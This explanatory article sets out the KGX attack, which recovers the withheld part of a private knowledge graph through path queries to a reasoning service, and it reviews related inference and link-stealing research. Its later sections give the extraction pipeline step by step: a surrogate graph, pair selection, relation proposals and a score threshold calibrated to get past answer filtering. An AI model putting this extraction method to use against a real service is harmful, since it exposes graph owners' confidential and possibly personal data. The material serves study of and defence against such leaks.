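# Reconstructing a hidden knowledge graph through path queries to a black-box reasoning service

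## What does a knowledge-graph reasoning service answer, and what does it withhold?

A knowledge graph is a collection of facts that each link two things by a named relation, for example that a drug acts on a gene, a patch mitigates a software flaw, or a scientist works at a university. Knowledge graphs support virtual assistants, fraud detection, biomedical research and the tracking of cyberattacks. Building a large one takes a lot of expert work, so many owners keep the graph private and offer a reasoning service, an interface that answers questions over the graph without showing it. If part of the graph is confidential, the service can remove the confidential items from its answers.

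In *All Your Knowledge Belongs to Us*, Xi (2025) showed that such deletion can fail. Xi's attack, KGX, sends a service many questions whose paths run through the confidential part of the graph and end outside it. It then checks the answers and combines the findings into a partial copy of the confidential part. Why this is possible depends on what the service computes and exactly what it deletes.

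### Entities, facts and queries

Entities are the things in a knowledge graph, and each belongs to a category such as drug, gene or disease. A relation is a type of link between entities, such as acts-on. A fact is an ordered triple of an entity, a relation and a second entity. For example, ⟨D1, acts-on, g1⟩ means that drug D1 acts on gene g1. This fact is also written in the literature as D1 –acts-on→ g1 or, in logic notation, acts-on(D1, g1). The graph is G = (N, E), where N is the set of entities and E is the set of facts.

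A toy graph with five facts will serve as the running example:

- D1 –acts-on→ g1
- D2 –acts-on→ g1
- D2 –acts-on→ g2
- g1 –linked-to→ E1
- g2 –linked-to→ E2

The drugs D1 and D2 and the diseases E1 and E2 are public. The genes g1 and g2 are hidden entities, which the service never names in an answer. All five facts here involve a gene, so they belong to the private part of the graph. A realistic graph would also have public facts, such as which drug treats which disease, and would be far bigger. *Embedding Logical Queries on Knowledge Graphs* (Hamilton, Bajaj and colleagues, 2018) uses a biomedical graph with 97,000 entities, 42 relations and more than 8 million facts.

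A path query starts at a known entity, the anchor, follows a stated sequence of relations and asks where it ends. Each relation along the way is one hop. "Which diseases have a link to a gene that D1 acts on?" is a path query of two hops:

T . ∃V : acts-on(D1, V) ∧ linked-to(V, T)

Here T is the target, the thing the user wants to know. V is a variable that can take any entity as its value, ∃ means "there is some", and ∧ means "and". With k hops from an anchor a, the general form is

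T . ∃V₁, …, Vₖ₋₁ : r₁(a, V₁) ∧ r₂(V₁, V₂) ∧ … ∧ rₖ(Vₖ₋₁, T).

The ∃ means that the user asks only for diseases connected to D1 by some gene. The answer lists those diseases and would omit the genes even if every gene were public.

Paths can also run backwards if the graph contains the reverse of each relation, which Ren, Hu and Leskovec (2020), in *Query2box*, added to their test graphs as a matter of routine. With r⁻¹ for the reverse of r, a user can put eight two-hop queries with non-empty answers to the toy graph from its public entities:

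| Anchor | Relations | Middle entities | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| D1 | acts-on, linked-to | g1 | E1 |
| D2 | acts-on, linked-to | g1, g2 | E1, E2 |
| E1 | linked-to⁻¹, acts-on⁻¹ | g1 | D1, D2 |
| E2 | linked-to⁻¹, acts-on⁻¹ | g2 | D2 |
| D1 | acts-on, acts-on⁻¹ | g1 | D1, D2 |
| D2 | acts-on, acts-on⁻¹ | g1, g2 | D1, D2 |
| E1 | linked-to⁻¹, linked-to | g1 | E1 |
| E2 | linked-to⁻¹, linked-to | g2 | E2 |

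The user sees the first, second and fourth columns. The third is what the provider wants to keep.

A conjunctive query joins several conditions with "and", so paths from several anchors must meet. A path query is the special case with one anchor and no branches. The answer to a conjunctive query depends on where the paths meet. The question "Which drugs act on a gene linked to both E1 and E2?" has no answer, because the paths must meet at a single gene, and E1 leads back only to g1 and E2 only to g2. The paths can instead meet one step later, at a drug, if the question is "Which drugs act on some gene linked to E1 and on some gene, perhaps another, linked to E2?" E1 leads back to D1 and D2, and E2 leads back to D2, so the answer is D2.

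### Looking an answer up

Two operations are enough to answer such queries from stored facts. Projection takes a set of entities S and a relation r and returns everything that r connects to any member of S. Intersection takes several sets and returns the entities they share. To find the diseases for D2, the system projects {D2} along acts-on to get {g1, g2}, then projects that set along linked-to to get {E1, E2}. To find the diseases linked to a gene that both drugs act on, it projects {D1} and {D2} separately along acts-on to get {g1} and {g1, g2}, intersects those sets to get {g1}, and projects {g1} along linked-to to get {E1}.

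A graph database carries out these steps literally, typically on a query in a language such as SPARQL. Its answers are only as good as the stored facts, which have large gaps. *Neural Graph Reasoning* (Ren, Galkin and colleagues, 2023), a survey of the field, cites counts showing that 93.8% of the people in Freebase, a public graph from which Google's own partly descends, had no recorded place of birth and 78.5% had no recorded nationality. The survey uses the example of a query for where the Turing Award winners in deep learning work. In an incomplete graph, the stored facts lead only to Geoffrey Hinton at the University of Toronto. The query misses Yoshua Bengio at Montréal and Yann LeCun at New York University because a link on the way to each is missing. Researchers call Toronto an "easy" answer because lookup finds it, and the other two "hard" because lookup does not.

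Lookup's second drawback is the time and memory it can take, because the intermediate sets can grow very fast with each hop. *Beta Embeddings for Multi-Hop Logical Reasoning in Knowledge Graphs* (Ren and Leskovec, 2020) describes the growth in time and memory as exponential.

### Computing an answer from embeddings

Embedding methods replace the sets with lists of numbers. Training gives every entity a list, called its embedding, and every relation an operation that turns one list into another. The service starts from the anchor's embedding and applies the operation for the first relation, then the one for the second. The resulting list represents the query, and the answers are the entities whose embeddings are closest to it.

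GQE (graph query embedding), by Hamilton and colleagues, is the simplest method to follow. Projection multiplies the current list by a learned matrix, with one matrix per relation. Intersection passes each incoming list through a small neural network, combines the outputs position by position (for example, by taking their mean or minimum), and multiplies the result by another learned matrix. An entity's score is the cosine of the angle between its embedding and the query's.

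Hamilton and colleagues proved that this procedure can reproduce exact lookup if the lists are long enough, and the toy graph shows how. Give each of the six entities one position in the order D1, D2, g1, g2, E1, E2, and let its embedding be a 1 in that position and 0 elsewhere. Let the matrix for each relation simply record which entities it joins. Then:

- acts-on turns D1, which is (1,0,0,0,0,0), into (0,0,1,0,0,0), which is g1.
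- acts-on turns D2, which is (0,1,0,0,0,0), into (0,0,1,1,0,0), which is g1 and g2 together.
- The minimum of the two, position by position, is (0,0,1,0,0,0), so g1 remains.
- linked-to turns that into (0,0,0,0,1,0), which is E1.

This is the earlier lookup written as arithmetic. It needs as many numbers per entity as there are entities, but Hamilton and colleagues used only 128 numbers for each of 97,000 entities in their experiments. That is too few to store each fact separately, so training has to find positions that satisfy millions of facts at once, and entities with similar neighbours end up with similar embeddings.

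That is why an embedding service can return facts that are missing from its graph. Suppose the curators of a full-sized drug graph never recorded that D1 acts on g1, but D1 shares many side effects and treated diseases with D2. The two drugs then get similar embeddings. Training has tuned the acts-on operation to carry D2 close to g1, so it carries D1 to nearly the same place, and g1 ranks high on the list for D1. The method fills in the missing link without a separate step, but it may also add a false link if D1 does not act on g1.

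Two later methods changed the shapes. Ren and colleagues objected that a single point is a poor stand-in for a set of many answers, and in Query2box they represented a query as a box with a centre and a size. An anchor is a box of size zero. Projection moves the box and enlarges it, since a relation can lead from one entity to many, and intersection produces a smaller box within the overlap of the others. The distance of an entity from the box is

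distance = distance outside the box + α × distance inside the box, with 0 < α < 1,

so that entities within the box all count as close. BetaE, the method of Ren and Leskovec, uses probability curves on the interval from 0 to 1 (Beta distributions) in place of boxes. A neural network for each relation does the projection, and a weighted product of the curves does the intersection. The gain is negation: turning the peaks of a curve into troughs represents "everything except", which neither points nor boxes can do.

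None of these methods keeps a list of the entities in the middle of a path. For D1's diseases, GQE computes a vector near g1 and continues to the next step. Xi tested KGX against simulated services of all three types, without giving the attack any information about which type it was querying.

### Ranked answers and how to grade them

Lookup returns a set of answers, whereas an embedding service ranks every entity in the graph by its distance from the query. The service returns only the top-k answers, and k was 10 by default in Xi's simulated services. Many services also attach a confidence score to each answer.

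In Xi's simulations, those scores came from the distance between embeddings. Commercial scores can have different scales. A sample response in Google's documentation for its Knowledge Graph Search API gives the singer Taylor Swift a score of 4850, while the best answer to Xi's test question "How to mitigate network vulnerabilities?" scored 0.0879 on the same service. A score of 4850 is not a probability, but scores can still rank answers and, after some calibration on questions with known answers, separate likely from unlikely ones. Google's interface searches for entities by keyword, identifier or type, and does not take path queries as such. According to Google's *Method entities.search*, it returns up to 20 entities by default and 500 at most. Google removed the score from the response in a later edition of the service.

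Researchers grade rankings with two measures. HIT@K is the share of correct answers that appear among the first K. Mean reciprocal rank, or MRR, is the average of 1/rank over the correct answers, so a correct answer scores 1 in first place and 1/10 in tenth. Cochez, Alivanistos and colleagues (2023) explain in *Approximate Answering of Graph Queries* that the usual convention is to skip the other correct answers when counting the rank of one of them, so that it does not score lower because other correct answers rank above it.

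The Turing Award question illustrates both. The survey by Ren and colleagues gives five scored candidates: Hinton at Toronto (40), Bengio at Montréal (35), Max Welling at Toronto (34), a nonsensical pair with a university as the person and Hinton as the university (33), and LeCun at New York (32). The first, second and fifth are right. With the other correct answers skipped, their ranks are 1, 1 and 3, so the MRR is (1 + 1 + 1/3)/3, or about 0.78. HIT@1 is two thirds and HIT@3 is 1. A user who saw only the top three candidates would get one false answer and miss LeCun.

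Performance on hard answers drops with each hop. When Ren, Hu and Leskovec tested Query2box on a subset of Freebase, its HIT@3 was 0.467 for one hop, 0.24 for two and 0.186 for three. Even these figures probably overstate the method's performance. *CQD-SHAP* (2025) notes that for several query types, up to 98% of the standard test queries need only one missing link, and stored facts supply the rest. *Counting Still Counts* (2025), which reviews the same line of criticism, reports that accuracy falls sharply when a method has to predict every link in the query.

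The benchmarks measure guesses about facts that were absent from training, so these results should not reassure a provider with secrets. In Xi's setting the private facts are in the training data, and a path through a hidden gene runs over links that the model was fitted to directly. Answers there should be better than on the benchmarks, though the fit is imperfect and a stored fact may not score highly.

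### What the provider withholds

Providers divide a graph into public and private parts for several reasons. Some sell tiered access and charge more for sensitive or expensive categories, or require a licence for them. In biomedicine, a provider may publish relations between drugs and diseases but withhold those between drugs and genes to protect privacy. The danger is more immediate in security, where a graph of software flaws may also record which systems still have them. Xi recalls that MITRE, which maintains a widely used catalogue of attack techniques, once accidentally published the internet addresses of more than a dozen unpatched systems and had to retract them. A graph can also have a private part that nobody planned, because providers retrain their models only occasionally and facts already deleted from the graph can remain in the embeddings.

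Leaving the private facts out of training is the most obvious way to protect them, but it reduces accuracy even on public questions. Xi therefore assumes that the provider trains on everything and relies on answer filtering, which removes hidden entities from an answer list before the user gets it.

In the toy graph, filtering works as intended on the one-hop query "Which genes does D2 act on?" It removes both true answers, g1 and g2. (An embedding service still returns a ranking of drugs and diseases, all with poor scores.) The filter changes nothing on the two-hop query from D2 to diseases, because both answers, E1 and E2, are public. The same holds for all eight queries in the table, since none has a gene among its answers, even though they all depend on the genes.

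Whether such an answer counts as private depends on the definition, and not everyone uses the one behind Xi's filter. Hu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Privacy-Preserved Neural Graph Databases*, attach privacy to individual facts. Their example is the question of where LeCun's collaborators with a Turing Award live. Toronto is a public entity, but if Hinton's place of residence is private and Toronto is an answer only because Hinton lives there, they class Toronto as a private answer to that question. Deleting the residence from the graph does not reliably protect it, since an embedding model may infer it like any other missing fact. By this standard, E1 would be a private answer for D1, and so would everything in the fourth column of the table. This stricter rule protects more, but a service that applied it to the toy graph by deletion would have no answers left to return.

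### What the attacker has, and what the attacker wants

Xi's attacker is an ordinary user who can make only a limited number of queries, called the query budget. The attacker has no access to the graph, the embeddings or the training data, and does not know the service's method or settings. The attacker also knows nothing about the private facts in advance.

The attacker needs some public knowledge, because a path query needs an anchor. By default, Xi gave the attacker half of the public facts, arguing that many graphs draw on sources anyone can download for free and that the service itself will answer questions about its public part. In a harder variant, the attacker started with only 100 or 200 public entities and no public facts. The attacker must also know the relation names, since every path query has to state them and KGX picks its relations from the graph's full list. This requirement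 is modest if the service documents its query language.

The attacker can work out which category is hidden by comparing answers. In Xi's security example, a query for countermeasures that starts from evidence of an attack returns concrete answers, while a query for the threat itself returns only low-confidence ones. This contrast suggests that the threats are in the private part of the graph. In the toy graph, the same test suggests that the genes are hidden.

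What the attacker cannot get from the answers is a hidden entity's name, because the filter removes every occurrence of it. Xi accordingly set a narrower goal, which is to recover the pattern of relations and the categories of the entities they join. For the toy graph, complete success would look like this, with x and y as unnamed genes:

- D1 –acts-on→ x
- D2 –acts-on→ x
- D2 –acts-on→ y
- x –linked-to→ E1
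- y –linked-to→ E2

Xi counts an extracted fact as correct if it matches the true graph, where matching starts from the public entities that both graphs share and works inwards, relation by relation. Here x would match g1 and y would match g2.

Xi argues that the pattern is worth having even without names, since a competitor could train a rival service on it and an attacker could use it to plan the insertion of false facts. Someone with outside sources, such as threat reports or clinical papers, might also be able to identify the unnamed entities. For example, a specialist may not find it hard to identify a gene that two known drugs act on and that is linked to a known disease. These uses are plausible, but Xi did not test them and leaves them to later work.

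## Why can withheld relations be inferred from permitted answers?

When a user asks the toy service which diseases have a link to a gene that D1 acts on, the service returns E1. The filter leaves E1 in place because E1 is public. But E1 is a correct answer only if

∃V : acts-on(D1, V) ∧ linked-to(V, E1),

which means that some entity joins D1 to E1. The acts-on relation runs only from drugs to genes, so that entity is a gene, and every gene in this graph is hidden. The user now knows two private facts, D1 –acts-on→ x and x –linked-to→ E1, and lacks only the name of x. Little of this came from the service. The user wrote both relations and their order into the question, and needed only to see whether anything public lay at the end.

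When a service looks up stored facts, missing answers are also informative. The service returns both E1 and E2 for D2, but only E1 for D1. Some gene y must therefore connect D2 to E2. D1 cannot act on y, because the service would then have returned E2 for D1. Since D1 does act on x, x and y are different genes. After two queries, the user knows that the private part contains at least two genes.

### Other explanations of a positive answer

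A realistic service could return E1 for D1 even if no hidden gene joined them.

The service might return E1 because of a public route. If only some genes are hidden and a public gene g3 also joins D1 to E1, the service would return E1 with or without g1. The user can check by taking the path one hop at a time, asking which genes D1 acts on and then which diseases each of those genes is linked to. If none of the public genes leads to E1, the route must pass through a gene that the service left out. This check works well on a lookup service, but a service that returns only ten answers might omit g3 because of that limit. Xi's attack uses a less demanding precaution and cuts from each path any hops at either end that are already in its own copy of the public facts. That copy is incomplete, so the attack could miss a public route. Finding a public route would not disprove the hidden one, but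 E1 would no longer be evidence for it.

An embedding service may also predict a link that its graph lacks. Because D1 resembles D2, the service might treat D1 as acting on g2 as well and return E2. The user would then infer that a gene connects D1 to E2, though the provider never recorded that connection. The link might be biologically true and useful to someone studying drugs, but a faithful copy of the provider's graph would not contain it. In a test on a graph of software flaws, Xi's attack paired the flaw CVE-2022-29141 with the countermeasure "disable-function", a fact that the private part of the graph does not contain. The cause could be a prediction of this kind or a mistake in combining paths.

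This explanation is the hardest to rule out from outside the service. A confidence score measures how well an entity fits the query, and an entity reached through a plausible link missing from the graph may score as well as one reached through a stored link. Querying the same path in reverse uses the same entity embeddings, so it could repeat the error. An outside source might confirm that the link is true, but only the provider's records can show whether the graph contains it.

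Finally, E1 might rank high by chance. An embedding service fills its list of ten even if nothing fits the query. The toy graph has only four public entities, so every list would contain all four, and E1's presence would not be evidence of a relation. It is stronger evidence in a large graph. UMLS, a medical graph in Xi's tests, has 400,000 entities, so a random ranking would put any given one in the top ten once in 40,000 queries. Half a million random guesses would still produce about a dozen false hits. Real rankings are also far from random, because a query that ends in linked-to moves diseases in general towards the top. If the graph had 2,000 diseases, a given one could reach the top ten by luck once in 200 queries. The attacker can reduce these false hits by requiring a minimum score, chosen by studying public paths known to be true or false. A reverse query is another check, since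 a coincidence is less likely in both directions.

In *NCSC Technical Report*, a mid-1990s survey for the US National Computer Security Center, Ashby, Jajodia and colleagues classify these inferences by strength into three channels. In a deductive channel, a user can formally prove the secret from permitted data. In an abductive channel, the proof also requires certain assumptions. In a probabilistic channel, the user can infer that the secret is more likely than the owner can accept. The toy query on a lookup service is a deductive channel. It becomes abductive if the user has to assume that no unseen public route exists, and probabilistic if the service ranks entities by their embeddings.

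### Filtering the answer or filtering its sources

This is an instance of the inference problem, in which users deduce hidden data from data they are allowed to see. Ashby and colleagues warn that such problems can arise when queries are "conditioned on data that are supposed to be invisible to the user", which is almost exactly what happens in the toy graph. Their remedy is to evaluate each query using only data that the user has clearance to see.

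Denning, Akl and colleagues (1987), in *Views for Multilevel Database Security*, had already made this a formal requirement, which they called the filtering axiom. For a user U and a query whose computation draws on a set of source data,

class(U) ≥ class(x) for every x in the source.

The condition applies to everything used to produce the answer, whereas the filter in Xi's simulated services applies only to the answer itself. If the toy service obeyed the axiom, it would remove the genes before searching and find no path from D1.

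Denning and colleagues added a rule that derived data must be at least as secret as the most secret item it comes from. In their example, a database of cargo flights, the total weight of an item on board is its unit weight times the quantity. If the total is top secret but both factors are merely secret, anyone cleared for secret data can calculate it. Labelling the total top secret protects it only if at least one factor is top secret too. By the same logic, E1 is harmless as the name of a disease, but the statement "E1 is an answer for D1" must be at least as secret as the gene that links them.

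Some of this early work treated the database as a graph. In 1988, according to Ashby and colleagues, Hinke proposed searching for alternative paths between two nodes to show designers where a permitted route revealed a classified connection. The method found simple chains of links but missed more complex inferences. It was meant for the database's owner, who could see every link, whereas KGX has to find such paths from outside.

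### When does an answer threaten privacy?

Hu and colleagues applied the idea to multi-hop queries. They trace a query's computation step by step and mark each intermediate result as private or public. S is the set that enters a step, and M is the set that leaves it. When several sets M¹, …, Mⁿ are combined, each has its own private and public part.

- **Projection** from a public entity gives a private result if only a private fact leads there. Projection from a private input gives a private result, M_private = P(S_private), because the result can expose the existence of that input. If public facts also lead to the same result, the risk is lower.
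- **Intersection** gives M_private = ⋂Mⁱ − ⋂Mⁱ_public. A result that satisfies every condition is private if it is private under any one of them.
- **Union** gives M_private = ⋃Mⁱ_private − ⋃Mⁱ_public. A result is private only if no condition yields it publicly.

The last two rules differ because "and" reveals more than "or". Suppose the toy graph also had a public fact that D1 treats E1. If a user asks for diseases that D1 treats *and* that are linked to a gene D1 acts on, the answer E1 implies that both conditions hold, including the private one. If the user replaces "and" with "or", the public treatment fact is enough to explain E1, so the answer reveals nothing about genes.

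The projection rule explains the earlier example of LeCun's collaborators with a Turing Award. Toronto is a private answer because only the private fact about Hinton leads there, whereas Montréal would be a public answer if Bengio's residence were public. If it were also public that Bengio had a home in Toronto, Toronto would no longer point to Hinton.

An attacker can also narrow down the answer by asking several questions. Hu and colleagues suggest asking where Turing Award winners born after 1940 lived, where those born before 1950 lived, and where LeCun's collaborators lived. Each question returns a list of places, and Hinton's home is likely to be on all three lists. However, a city on all three lists may not be Hinton's home, since it could be on each list because of a different person.

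The projection rule also covers Xi's setting, where the private item is an unnamed entity in the middle of the path. In the toy graph, the rule marks g1 as private at the first hop and E1 at the second. But the rules mark only the answers a service returns, so they do not cover the inference from E2's absence that D1 does not act on y.

### How much do unprotected models leak?

Hu and colleagues measured how well ordinary embedding models retrieve private answers. They used versions of three public graphs (Freebase, DBpedia and YAGO) that include attributes such as dates, and randomly marked some attribute facts as private. On the Freebase version, FB15k-N, GQE had an HR@3 (HIT@3 in percent) of 28.99 for private answers and 21.99 for public ones. HR@3 was higher for private answers in all nine combinations of graph and embedding method. The gap was widest for Query2box on DBpedia, with 42.19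 for private answers and 15.94 for public ones.

It would be wrong to conclude that models learn secrets better than other facts. The two groups of answers come from different mixtures of questions. On FB15k-N, one type of query, in which a two-hop path and a one-hop path meet at the answer, supplied 49% of the private test answers and 20% of the public ones. The averages may therefore not compare like with like. Hu and colleagues also published the scores of their protected models by query type, each with its ratio to the unprotected score. Dividing one by the other gives the MRR of unprotected GQE on FB15k-N, in percent:

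| Query type | Public answers | Private answers |
|---|---|---|
| One hop | 14.9 | 3.9 |
| Two hops | 7.0 | 13.2 |
| Two conditions on the answer | 26.4 | 25.8 |
| Three conditions on the answer | 47.9 | 58.2 |
| A two-hop and a one-hop path meet at the answer | 17.5 | 30.2 |
| Two conditions, then one more hop | 8.7 | 17.4 |
| Either of two conditions | 7.0 | 11.5 |
| Either of two conditions, then one more hop | 4.2 | 7.6 |

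The model did much worse on private answers than on public ones when asked directly, but it did better on private answers for six of the seven kinds of composed question. A provider who tested only direct questions would have badly underestimated the leak.

The experiment measured retrieval and did not include an attack. Hu and colleagues knew which answers were right, but a user who sees three candidates has to choose among them. The models' better results on private questions may also partly reflect memorization. The public test answers could not be found by searching the training and validation facts, but Hu and colleagues write that they trained all the models with the private attributes. If the unprotected models fitted those facts directly, they had an advantage on the private questions. Either way, the test shows that ordinary training does not keep private answers out of the top ranks,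 so Hu and colleagues changed the training.

### From ranks and single links to a connected graph

A ranking can leak hidden data even without scores. In *Rank-Based Inference Over Web Databases*, Rahman, Liu and colleagues (2014) studied websites that hide some fields of a user's profile but still use them to order search results. On Renren, a Chinese social network, a searcher whose profile listed Beijing as their hometown looked up a user who had made his hometown private. The user appeared third in the results. After the searcher changed their hometown to Shanghai, the same search ranked that user first, ahead of several users with the same name who publicly listed Shanghai as their hometown.

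That was strong evidence of a Shanghai hometown, though not proof. Rahman and colleagues showed that a few more queries could prove it if the ranking meets two conditions. If two profiles differ in only one field, the one that matches the query in that field must rank higher. And if one profile already outranks another, changing the query to match the higher one in a further field must not reverse their order. They also note that random ranks would reveal nothing, because the hidden fields would not affect them. A user of an embedding service has less basis for inference, because the service's errors need not meet any such conditions.

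Links can leak in a similar way. In *Stealing Links from Graph Neural Networks*, He, Jia and colleagues (2020) attacked models that classify the nodes of a graph, for example to detect fake accounts on a social network. A graph neural network computes its prediction for a node partly from the node's neighbours, so two linked nodes tend to get similar predictions. The simplest attack asks for the predictions for two nodes and measures how far apart they are. He and colleagues measured its success by AUC, the probability that the attack ranks a randomly chosen linked pair above a randomly chosen unlinked pair (0.5 is chance). The AUC was 0.959 on Citeseer, a graph of citations between papers, but only 0.635 on ENZYMES, a chemical graph. An attacker who already knew some of the links and trained a classifier on them reached 0.973 on Citeseer and 0.882 on ENZYMES.

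Later attacks relied less on similarity or on prior knowledge. Zhang (2024), in *LinkThief*, pointed out that comparing predictions misses links between dissimilar nodes, and added information about the structure around each pair. *Link Stealing Attacks Against Inductive Graph Neural Networks* (2024) found that predictions reveal links even if the attacker knows nothing about the graph's structure.

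Even a good test for single links is a poor way to rebuild a graph, because most pairs in a real graph have no link. He and colleagues used equal numbers of linked and unlinked pairs. When they sorted the Citeseer pairs into two clusters by distance, precision was 0.788 and recall 0.991, so about 27% of the unlinked pairs were misclassified as linked. If only one pair in a thousand were linked, the same error rates would give about 270 false links for every true one. *DM4Steal* (2024) moves closer to reconstruction by training a diffusion model, a type of generative model, to produce graphs from whatever the attacker already knows.

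Apart from the difference in scale, Xi and colleagues' attacker can name both nodes of a pair and wants to know only whether some link joins them. An attacker on the toy service cannot ask about D1 and g1, because the service never names g1. The attacker can instead use a path query, which starts and ends at public entities and also specifies the type and direction of each link. But each positive answer involves an unnamed gene in the middle of the path, and the attacker has to work out which answers involve the same gene.

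That step determines whether the result is usable. When Xi treated the middle entities of every path as new, the attack on the graph of software flaws extracted 94,490 private entities, though only 3,131 existed. It still found 85% of the real ones, but precision was below 3%. In the toy graph, the paths from D1 to E1, from D2 to E1 and from D2 to E2 produce three unnamed genes, though only two exist. Two of the earlier conjunctive queries can identify the duplicate. The query for diseases linked to a gene that both drugs act on returned E1, so a single gene can account for the first two paths. The query for drugs that act on a gene linked to both diseases returned nothing, so D2's two paths must run through different genes.

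## How does the attack build a graph from path queries?

KGX, Xi's attack, looks for chains of relations that connect public entities, which it can name, through the private part of the graph. It first builds a surrogate graph, the attacker's own partial copy of the public part. It then repeatedly picks two public entities, proposes a sequence of relations that might connect them, and checks the proposal against the service's answers. If the proposal passes, KGX records it as a validated path with an unnamed entity at each hidden stop. It uses part of its query budget to decide whether two of these unnamed entities are the same and should be merged.

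The attacker does all the guessing. The service receives only anchors and relations, so a poor guess wastes a query, but it adds a false fact to the extracted graph only if the check also fails to catch it.

### Mapping the public part

By default, the attacker holds half of the public facts, and these form the surrogate graph. In the harder variant, the attacker starts with only a few public entities, called seeds, and KGX has to grow the surrogate with one-hop queries. It queries each relation from a seed and stores the good answers as facts. The entities in those answers then serve as anchors for the next round. Because this process follows links, it cannot reach regions of the public part that are not connected to any seed.

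An embedding service always returns ten answers, so the attacker has to screen them. If a drug has one manufacturer and the attacker stores all ten answers, nine of the new facts are false. These errors matter later because KGX uses the surrogate to guide its search for paths and to recognise hops that are already public.

One-hop queries also reveal withheld categories through the contrast between good and poor answers, which relation names make easier to interpret. For example, if acts-on links drugs to genes, and acts-on queries return poor answers for every drug while queries using other relations return good answers for the same drugs, then genes are probably the withheld category.

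On the toy graph, the attacker starts with D1, D2, E1 and E2. The only four one-hop queries that make sense are acts-on from each drug and linked-to⁻¹ from each disease. A lookup service returns nothing for any of them. The surrogate therefore has four entities and no facts, and both relations indicate that the missing entities are genes.

The inference would be much weaker if the provider hid only some of the genes. The acts-on queries would return the public genes with good scores, and nothing in those lists would show that others were missing.

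### Choosing where a path starts and ends

A graph of 400,000 entities, the size of the medical graph in Xi's tests, has about 80 billion pairs. No attacker can try them all, and most have no short path between them. KGX therefore combines exploration, which picks pairs at random, with exploitation, which picks pairs near the ends of paths that have already passed the check. Exploitation relies on the assumption that private facts cluster. For example, a gene that connects one drug to one disease may well connect related drugs to related diseases.

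Exploration wastes many queries on pairs with no path between them, but it can reach separate clusters of private facts. Exploitation has a better hit rate but stays near its first hits, so it would never reach those clusters on its own. The mix probably still favours well-connected regions, since they produce more hits and each hit leads to more queries nearby.

Exploitation also helps with merging, because KGX can compare two paths only if they share an end. With 100 random pairs from 400,000 entities, the chance that at least two of them share an entity is only about 5%. Exploitation stays near earlier hits, so it keeps returning to the same drugs and diseases and produces overlapping paths.

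Suppose the first random pair in the toy graph is D1 and E1, and it leads to a validated path. The attacker would then keep one end and vary the other, trying D2 with E1 and D1 with E2, and later D2 with E2. These four pairs cover every combination of a drug and a disease in the graph.

### Proposing the relations in between

KGX proposes a sequence of relations by adapting a method designed for a graph that its user can see. In *DeepPath*, Xiong, Hoang and Wang (2017) trained a program to find chains of relations that explain a known type of fact. In their example, Neymar plays for Barcelona and Barcelona is in La Liga, so Neymar plays in La Liga.

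The program moves one relation at a time. At step t its state consists of two lists of numbers,

s_t = (e_t, e_target − e_t),

where e_t is the embedding of the current entity and e_target is that of the target. The second list is the remaining difference, which gives the distance and direction still to go. A neural network called the policy turns the state into a probability for every relation in the graph. The program draws a relation according to those probabilities, and this choice is its action.

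Random choices would almost never succeed. One of the test graphs had 200 relations, or 400 with their reverses, which gives 400¹⁰ possible sequences of ten steps. Xiong and colleagues therefore began by training the policy to imitate paths that an ordinary search had found. Because such a search favours short paths, they made it pass through a randomly chosen entity on the way. They then refined the policy with a reward for each successful path p:

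R = λ₁ × 1 + λ₂ × (1 / length of p) − λ₃ × (average similarity of p to earlier paths).

The first term rewards reaching the target, the second favours short paths, and the third discourages repetition. The weights λ set their relative importance. The trained program predicted missing links better overall than an older method based on random walks, and it used an average of 20.3 paths per task, compared with 137.2 for the older method. A small set of proposed paths is attractive to an attacker who must make a query for each one.

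DeepPath cannot run unchanged on a private graph because its program must look up where each relation it picks leads. If the link exists, the program moves to the next entity; otherwise, it stays put and receives a penalty. An attacker cannot look up D1's neighbours among the genes, so KGX instead calculates the next position with learned projection operators like those inside an embedding service. These operators produce a position whether or not the attacker knows of an entity there.

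A made-up embedding with two numbers per entity shows how this works. Put D1 at (0, 0) and E1 at (1, 1), and let acts-on add (1, 0) to a position and linked-to add (0, 1). (This is close to practice: in Query2box, a relation moves the centre of a box by adding a learned list of numbers to it.)

| Step | Position | Remaining difference | Relation chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 0) | (1, 1) | acts-on |
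| 1 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | linked-to |
| 2 | (1, 1) | (0, 0) | stop |

After the first hop, the remaining difference equals the move that linked-to makes, so a good policy would choose linked-to. The walk stops when the calculated position is close to the target, or when the path reaches its maximum length. The attacker never finds out what is at (1, 0), and this is not needed for the proposal. The output is only the sequence acts-on, linked-to.

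These calculations depend on the facts in the surrogate. If a relation occurs only among private facts, the surrogate has no examples of where it leads, even if the attacker knows its name. The toy graph's surrogate contains no facts at all, but the attacker can work from categories instead. The graph has four relations, counting reverses, and so 16 possible two-hop sequences, but only acts-on followed by linked-to runs from a drug through a gene to a disease.

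KGX also trims each path by removing hops at either end that are already in the surrogate. Suppose the graph contains the public fact that D3 is similar to D1, and the search finds a path from D3 to D1, then to a gene, then to E1. If the surrogate contains the first hop, KGX removes it and keeps the rest, since only the rest concerns the private facts. If the surrogate lacks that hop, the extracted graph gains an unnamed drug between D3 and the gene, so D1, a public entity, counts as hidden. An attacker could catch this particular error from the unnamed entity's category, since drugs are not withheld, and could get the drug's name with a one-hop query from D3.

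### Checking a proposed path

The attacker tests a proposed path by sending the service the path's anchor and sequence of relations, then checking how well the intended end fits the answers. KGX has two ways to determine whether the fit is good enough.

If the service provides confidence scores, KGX can accept answers that score above a threshold. To choose the threshold, the attacker sends 1,000 to 2,000 calibration queries about public facts with known answers, then sets it above the score of every false answer to these queries.

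A simple calculation indicates how strict this rule is. If the attacker has n false answers, and new false answers resemble them, the chance that a new one scores higher than all n is

1 / (n + 1).

With 1,000 false answers, about one new false answer in 1,001 would pass. Whether that rate is low enough depends on how many false paths the attacker tests. If the attacker checks 100,000 false proposals, about 100 of them pass. If the same batch contains only 100 true paths, about half of the accepted paths are wrong even if every true one passes. The quality of the proposals therefore affects the precision of the result as well as its cost.

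The threshold is also sensitive to a single labelling error. The surrogate is incomplete, so the attacker may label a true public fact false because the surrogate lacks it. If the service gives that fact a very high score, the threshold rises above almost every other score, and KGX rejects true paths. Answers that are false for an independent reason, such as a disease named as a manufacturer, are safer to use, but they may be easier to reject than the plausible errors that matter most. An attacker with bare seeds also starts with no answers labelled true or false.

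Scores may also not be comparable across paths of different lengths. Because each hop in Query2box can enlarge the box, a good score may be easier to get after three hops than after one. A careful attacker would calibrate scores separately for each path length.

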